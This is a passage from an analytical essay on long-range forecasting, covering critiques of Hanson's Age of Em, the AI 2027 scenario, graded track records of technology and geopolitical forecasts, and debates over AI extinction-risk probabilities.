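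The academic reviewers mostly preferred the method to the results. Baum (2017), in *Book Review*, welcomed the use of social science in a field dominated by physical scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, but thought the book sometimes went into too much detail. He was not persuaded that a world of ems would be good. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, found the details debatable and noted that all our evidence about how societies behave comes from the past. It therefore matters which patterns in that evidence would continue.

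### Which regularities should survive

Accounting identities hold after any transformation. If the number of ems doubles every month and total output doubles every two months, output per em halves every two months. This follows whatever the ems are like, but it doesn't show whether the two growth rates are right.

Regularities that come from scarcity should last as long as someone wants more than there is. For example, running an em twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware. If hardware is limited, people who want to speed up one em will have to slow another down or give up something else.

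Selection occurs when copies resemble their originals but differ from one another, and those differences affect which ones get copied again. Hanson argued in 1994 that under these conditions, ems who are shy about copying themselves would become a small minority, while those who copied themselves just for pleasure would run out of money. The same reasoning applies to bacteria, but it would not apply to ems if a single authority decided which copies to make.

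Hanson takes other regularities from human biology. People lose about 0.1% of their mental performance per minute of work and regain 1% per minute of rest, so they need breaks for about a tenth of the working day. He infers that many em tasks would last about an hour. This inference holds only until somebody edits out fatigue. Copying can also get around a biological limit without changing the biology. An employer could let an em sleep for one night, save the rested mind, and start every shift with a fresh copy, so work would never stop for sleep again.

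Other regularities depend on present institutions. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone, much as workers today do not rob pensioners, because everyone's savings depend on the same laws. Ems would no longer have that reason if they built separate legal and financial systems.

Slavery is a hard case. Most employers today do not own their workers, and it isn't obvious whether this is because the law forbids it or because free workers produce more. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that, apart from law and morality, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know what each worker can do. With ems, they could find out by running a few dozen copies under extreme threats, then punish every later copy that did worse. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that owning workers brings little profit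 when wages are near subsistence.

The argument about profit is weaker than it looks. Suppose an em costs $1,000 a year to run and produces $1,100 worth of work, so its owner gains $100. If threats raised its output by 10%, to $1,210, the owner's gain would more than double. When margins are thin, competition rewards even small advantages, so the argument depends on whether threats raise or lower output. The evidence from history is also disputed. Bradley Hansen, an economic historian who wrote that he had no idea what an em was, called some statements in Hanson's summary of the research on slavery "simply wrong" (*Robin Hanson on Slavery*, 2016). A forecaster who borrows from dozens of fields will probably make mistakes in several of them.

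Even a long-standing pattern can stop holding for a time. Incomes in rich countries rose well above subsistence, but Hanson expects near-subsistence incomes to return because copying emulated minds would let the population grow faster than output again.

### Long stories and many routes

A scenario with many steps has the same weakness as Drexler's machine with its many parts. If it has ten steps and each has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is

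0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If the steps are independent, each one's chance is the same whether or not the others happen, so the forecaster can multiply their chances. Otherwise she can't multiply the steps' overall chances. For example, ten steps might each have a 90% chance of happening. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that all ten happen is also 90%. If exactly one of them always fails, but it could be any of the ten, that chance is zero.

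An outcome with several routes works the other way, like a wave of space colonisation that any one of several agents could launch. If there are ten independent routes and each has only a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Each single story is then improbable, but the outcome they share is more likely than not, provided the routes are independent. If all ten require cheap computing, which has a 50% chance, and each then has an independent 10% chance, the probability of the outcome falls to about 33%.

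Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of a whole story, or of a claim that needs every step. When any one of several routes is enough to produce a broad outcome, the outcome's probability comes from adding up the routes. For example, either ems or other machines could cause very low wages. A forecast of how ems would swear requires that ems exist and that they keep human feelings about swearing. The wage argument doesn't depend on that forecast, so a mistake about swearing would leave the other forecasts unaffected. Much of *The Age of Em* is built this way, with many separate forecasts that rest on a few shared assumptions.

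Caplan used the calculation for many routes against Hanson's hope that ems would respect human property. An em running a thousand times faster than a person would live through a millennium in one calendar year, and faster ems through several. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing everything humans own, and a hundred generations pass in a year, the chance that one of them does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee. In a later post on Econlib (2016), Caplan said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year. By his figures, the chance doesn't pass 50% until the second year. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays at 0.5% for every generation, however peaceful the earlier ones were. If the danger lies mainly in how people write the first laws for ems, a hundred peaceful generations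 would be evidence that the laws work, and the risk from later generations would be lower.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, tells a story, with dates, in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Hanson assumes a finished technology and describes the world around it, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and began again.

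AI 2027 is based on trends in computing power and AI performance, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In the ending written first, AI kills nearly everyone. A more hopeful ending, added later, branches off when the leading company decides to slow down.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors called their task impossible but worth attempting, and compared it to the war games in which American officers rehearse a conflict over Taiwan. Writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. They also wanted predictions concrete enough that people could later check who was right, and they invited others to write rival scenarios. Readers can already score the early predictions, whereas Hanson placed his ems "within perhaps a century".

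When the scenario was published, its writers thought 2027, the date in the title, was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 and less to each year after it. 2027 is her most likely year, but she thinks there is a 75% chance that human-level AI will arrive later. A writer who has to pick one year for a story can therefore choose the most likely one and still expect it to be wrong.

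### When "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that writing about speculative technology often begins with a mere possibility and ends by treating it as something that needs attention now. It is legitimate to say that if people ever conquered ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But the "if" tends to get dropped, and anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing is then accused of letting people die. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which is limited, on imaginary problems when real ones needed it.

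Hanson, as quoted by Alexander, expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures suggest that he gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance of holding. Yet he writes as though ems already exist, saying that they trust their clans and usually have a right to suicide. Repeating "if ems exist" in every sentence would make the book unreadable, but a reader who forgets the condition will overestimate how likely the analysis is to be useful, using the 30% figure instead of the 10% one.

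In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that limiting ethical debate to likely developments would leave scientists without guidance on where their research might lead. The attention a possibility deserves also depends on what is at stake, so an unlikely one can deserve more than a likely one. Nobody can decide which possibilities to ignore without first thinking about some of them.

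Roache's reply answers the complaint about wasted concern better than it answers the complaint about the missing condition. A one-in-three chance that nearly everyone loses their wages is worth preparing for. Hanson advises people who live on their wages to acquire other assets, such as shares and property. They would lose little by doing so if ems never arrived, and the assets would help just as much if some other machine took the jobs. Giving up a career now because ems will one day do the work would make sense only to someone who overlooked the possibility that ems never arrive.

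## What the record of long-range forecasts shows

Hanson did not predict a date for ems that is near enough to check, but other forecasters have dated their predictions. Many of those dates have passed, so we can try to count how often such forecasts are right.

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had graded forecasts of ten years or more. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he found only a few and could learn little from them. He considered grading some old forecasts himself but decided the results would probably not be worth the effort.

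### Why most old forecasts have no score

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964 forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This could fairly describe the internet, but when it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

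Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the United States population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to grade it found two sources for the true figure, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15.

Few of the forecasters said how confident they were, and those who did mostly used words such as "possibly" or "likely". Such words can mislead. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

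A high hit rate proves little on its own. Anyone can correctly predict that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years. To judge a forecaster's skill, we need to know how well an ordinary educated person, or a simple rule such as extending the trend, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser seldom found such a comparison. He also found that forecasters rarely had much reason to try hard, since nobody had planned to check their answers. Hardly any of the studies could show which methods had helped.

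The choice of scoring rule can also distort the results. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, and the researchers treated each one as a prediction of the year in which something would first happen. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. They also marked a 1975 forecast about antennas in 1985 as 13 years off, because the antennas had been in place since 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

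### New technologies, 20 to 33 years ahead

The studies that did produce scores mostly concern technology. One of the earliest, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. People with general technical expertise were at most slightly more accurate than others, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

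In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the list. Each expert rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45% passed. The experts gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

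A 45% hit rate would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had claimed about that much. They wrote that responsible people thought each innovation very likely before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. In a separate list of "less likely" possibilities, they called success an even-money bet, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser works out that this means a probability between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the main list higher still. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance, their Brier score was

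0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45,

compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggests a reason that Kahn and Wiener could have used at the time. By 1967, computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years, so forecasters had a trend to extend. They had no such trend for human hibernation.

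Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a higher figure. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology counted as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, sold one or used one, even as an experiment. The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found much the same pattern.

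Some of the choices behind the 0.76 make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess, such as a "growing role of information", and statements about technologies too secret to check in public sources. Other choices make the forecasters look less accurate. When a source wrote that something might be possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a statement that it would exist. They also scored contradictory forecasts, which could not all be entirely right. One source expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another expected none on any aircraft or ground vehicle. The sources disagreed about lasers in the same way. These are four of the nine statements on direct-fire weapons, the category with the lowest average, 0.50.

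The study also has a gap that Kott and Perconti consider profound. They scored the predictions forecasters made but not the developments they missed. An army could have ten correct forecasts and still lose a war to a weapon that none of them covered. Since unawareness is the main reason to doubt forecasts of a transformed world, a score that leaves out what forecasters missed can do little to remove that doubt.

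Kott and Perconti contrast their result of 76% with an earlier count, in which only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. The earlier count required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 succeeded only if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016. If it arrived in 1999, the forecast failed under that rule but would have passed under Kott and Perconti's, which required only that the technology exist by the stated date. Part of the gap between the two results may therefore reflect how much easier it is to predict what people will build than when they will build it.

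Kott and Perconti conclude from their figure that the long-term future of technology "is not unknowable". They repeated the advice for NATO's research managers in 2025. The evidence supports their conclusion for technologies that somebody was already working on or at least discussing.

### Three science-fiction writers

Kahn had a reputation as a forecaster to defend, and army scientists chose the weapons they studied partly because they expected them to work. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people forecast when they are not famous for it. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their essays, interviews and other nonfiction. Karnofsky then counted the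 predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving those out | Share right, counting those as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

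Karnofsky thinks this record is fine for people who were mostly guessing off the cuff. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two off the ground.

A harsher verdict is reasonable. Counting near misses as misses lowers every writer's score, as the last column shows. The overall figures also mix safe predictions with bold ones. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people already believed. Heinlein got 14 of his 34 resolved predictions about technology right, but only one of his 17 difficult predictions on any subject. Many of his successes were safe predictions, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted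 in one place that people would conquer the common cold and in another that they would still be looking for a cure, so one of the two was bound to be right. Clarke got 14 difficult predictions right and 10 wrong, a better record than on his other predictions.

The grading is open to dispute. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) objected. The first person orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right unless he meant ordinary passenger travel.

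Of the original 458 predictions, 25 were difficult, concerned technology and had a definite date. Of those 25, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. Karnofsky can reasonably say that the writers were not guessing blindly, but 25 predictions are too few to show how good the writers were at forecasting.

Karnofsky also reports two assessments of a long list of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. For 2019, the false or mostly false ones outnumbered the others by nearly three to one. Kurzweil usually assumes that exponential progress will continue or speed up. In 2001, for example, he expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. It was rising much more slowly then, and still is.

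Karnofsky points out that overconfident forecasters can still be informative. If a forecaster claims 90% confidence but is right about 45% of surprising developments, readers can adjust for her overconfidence and still learn from her predictions. He also argues that recent forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, weighed objections and practised stating probabilities. He may be right, but the evidence that effort improves forecasts comes mainly from questions that resolve within about a year, and Wise found that experts on a technology were no better than other people at predicting its future.

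Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy and culture. How the scores compare across these two groups matters more for a transformed world than the overall hit rates. Subtracting one set of Karnofsky's figures from the other gives the results for predictions about effects.

| Writer | Capabilities: right / wrong | Economic and cultural effects: right / wrong |
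|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 / 4 | 12 / 25 |
| Clarke | 85 / 82 | 44 / 66 |
| Heinlein | 14 / 20 | 5 / 21 |
| All three | 110 / 106 (51%) | 61 / 112 (35%) |

All three writers predicted technologies more accurately than their effects. Wise found the same pattern in predictions made between 1890 and 1940, where forecasts of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Questions about life after superintelligence are mostly about effects, so we should expect the answers to be less accurate than the headline figures for technology forecasts.

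### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

None of these forecasters gave numerical probabilities for most of their predictions, so nobody could properly measure their calibration or resolution. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments Sotala cites, did collect such probabilities. He, Karvetski and two other colleagues report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

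In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock gave specialists and non-specialists a list of countries and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. He chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. He looked for questions between the impossible, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and the obvious, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a bomb.

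Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

Uncertainty is what a forecaster would score by always stating the overall base rate. The table gives averages over the three periods.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.046 |
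| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.076 | 0.023 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.128 | 0.038 |

Specialists and non-specialists were both well calibrated. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had twice the resolution of the non-specialists and less than half the error of a forecaster who stated the base rate. At both 10 and 25 years, they also did much better than predicting no change or stating the actual frequency of change for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

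These results are the best evidence that some people can tell likely political outcomes from unlikely ones 25 years ahead, but they come from a very small study. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them specialists. The 1997 group had 34, of whom 11 were specialists on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends on how they rated three countries. The forecasters had to answer in steps of 10% and were told to round anything closer to zero down to zero. Of their answers, 65% were zero. Most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

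They also asked how the scores would look if history had gone differently. When they consulted colleagues, only one alternative seemed at least moderately plausible, which was Iran building a nuclear bomb before 2022. That would have increased the specialists' lead. A nuclear war before 2022, which specialists had taken less seriously than other people had, would have eliminated their lead. This matters when past scores are used to decide whom to trust about a catastrophe, because the forecasters with the best record may owe part of it to having dismissed a catastrophe that happened not to occur.

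Open Philanthropy's review shows that the accuracy of expert predictions in Tetlock's original data declined modestly with time, although he had written in an earlier book that it declined toward chance five years out. Many people took his statement to mean that forecasts more than a few years ahead are worthless. In the data, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. The later results are consistent with this, with accuracy falling slowly on some questions and quickly on others.

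Long-range forecasters can also go wrong by adding up risks badly. As in Caplan's calculation about ems, small risks accumulate. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent of other years, comes to about 63% over a century. People who judge by their impression of how dangerous the world is may give nearly the same answer for 10 years as for 100. Tetlock also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war over 50 and 100 years, and the last of those forecasts will come due in 2097.

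### Forecasts of AI

Among the candidates for a radical transformation, only AI has forecasts whose target dates have started to pass. The early forecasts have a poor record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts and non-experts gave much the same answers. Predictions that had already failed were similar to those that could still come true. This is good evidence that the predictors had no reliable method. It isn't evidence that human-level AI will always be twenty years away, since a forecast of twenty years will be correct if it is made twenty years before AI arrives.

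Later surveys asked more people but had other problems. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. AI Impacts asked other researchers in the same survey when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. New evidence might explain the thirteen-year change between surveys, but it can't explain the gap within one survey. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* says the long-range answers in a forecasting tournament "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts, and the same seems true of the answers here.

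The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried to connect distant forecasts with ones that anyone can check. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to human survival with 169 participants, including experts on those threats and superforecasters (people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments). Some questions concerned the year 2100 and others the next few years. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

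When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, neither group had been significantly more accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. Before moving other AI forecasts to earlier dates, a forecaster would need to know that they also underestimate progress, because Simon overestimated it, as did Kurzweil more often than not.

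The institute had hoped to use the near-term scores to judge whose view of the distant future to trust, but participants who did well on the near-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly. Near-term skill may not carry over to the question of extinction, or a few years of ordinary questions may contain too little information about the matters on which the two groups disagree. Either way, the scores give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3% or the reverse.

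AI systems now make forecasts too, and the institute compares them with human forecasters on a running benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025 the best language model had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, and superforecasters had 0.081. By extending the trend, the institute expected language models to catch up in about a year. The questions resolve within days or months, and no language model has existed long enough to have a 25-year record. Researchers can't easily construct one from old questions either, because a recent model's training text probably includes the answers. If language models become better forecasters than people, their users will still have to wait as long as Tetlock did to find out whether the models' long-range forecasts are accurate.

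### What past scores can say about a transformation

Nearly all these forecasts concern ordinary change. Between 1988 and 2022, three more countries declared themselves nuclear powers, but countries, governments and treaties still behaved in ways that a specialist trained in the 1970s would recognise. The specialists could therefore use what they had learned from earlier cases. The army's sensors also improved along lines that engineers already understood. High scores on such questions show that people can forecast 25 years ahead while the system keeps to its pattern, but not how accurate forecasts are when there is a regime shift, because hardly any of the scored questions involve one.

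Scorers also have to choose questions with clear answers, and those may be unusually easy to forecast. A question has a clear answer when its terms keep their meaning until the date arrives. "Will Pakistan test a nuclear weapon?" meant the same in 1998 as in 1988, but what was eventually built only loosely fitted the words of "Will there be wide access to a central data storage facility?" The more an event changes the world, the more likely it is to change what the words in the forecast refer to. Forecasts about the largest changes therefore tend to go unscored, and a forecaster who foresaw the shape of such a change may get no credit for it.

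Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of past drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction caused by AI. An astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a survey of the sky, but nobody has a similar theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, and they regard the resulting figures as feelings expressed as numbers. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these figures.

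Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on common events gives little information about how they handle very rare ones. This weakens the usual defence of personal judgement, which is that some people have good records. A simple calculation supports their argument. Suppose we could watch 100 worlds like ours, each with an independent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The chance that all 100 survive is 0.9962¹⁰⁰, or about 68%, if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, and 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the experts' 3% is right. So even survival in all 100 worlds would be only fairly strong evidence against the higher figure, and we can observe only one world. If humanity is still here in 2100, the experts' Brier score on this question will be 0.0009 and the superforecasters' will be 0.00001. Both scores are excellent, even though the experts' estimate of the risk was about eight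 times the superforecasters'.

One defense of such probabilities, which Scott Alexander had made earlier in 2024 in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, is that a number expresses a belief more clearly than words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, "25%" would have given Kennedy a better idea of what his advisers believed than "fair chance" did, even though nobody could have derived the 25% from a theory or a set of similar invasions. But stating a belief clearly doesn't make it reliable, and Kennedy would still have had to decide whether to trust his advisers' estimate.

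Another reply is that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Nobody had a good reference class for Pakistan's nuclear tests either, since each country that had built a bomb had done so for its own reasons. Specialists still managed to rank the candidates, which shows that personal judgement can contain information that no formal method supplies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that proliferation specialists had seen several countries build bombs and others give up, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation meet a superintelligence. Judgement is probably worth something in both cases, but nobody can yet measure its value in the second.

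Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the danger turned out to be negligible, which would include better computer security. The most practical objection is that some other measures, such as a long halt to training the most capable systems, would be very expensive but well worth it if the danger is 3%, and not if it is negligible. A government that refuses to consider any probability will in practice reject all such measures, just as if it had decided the probability was close to zero.
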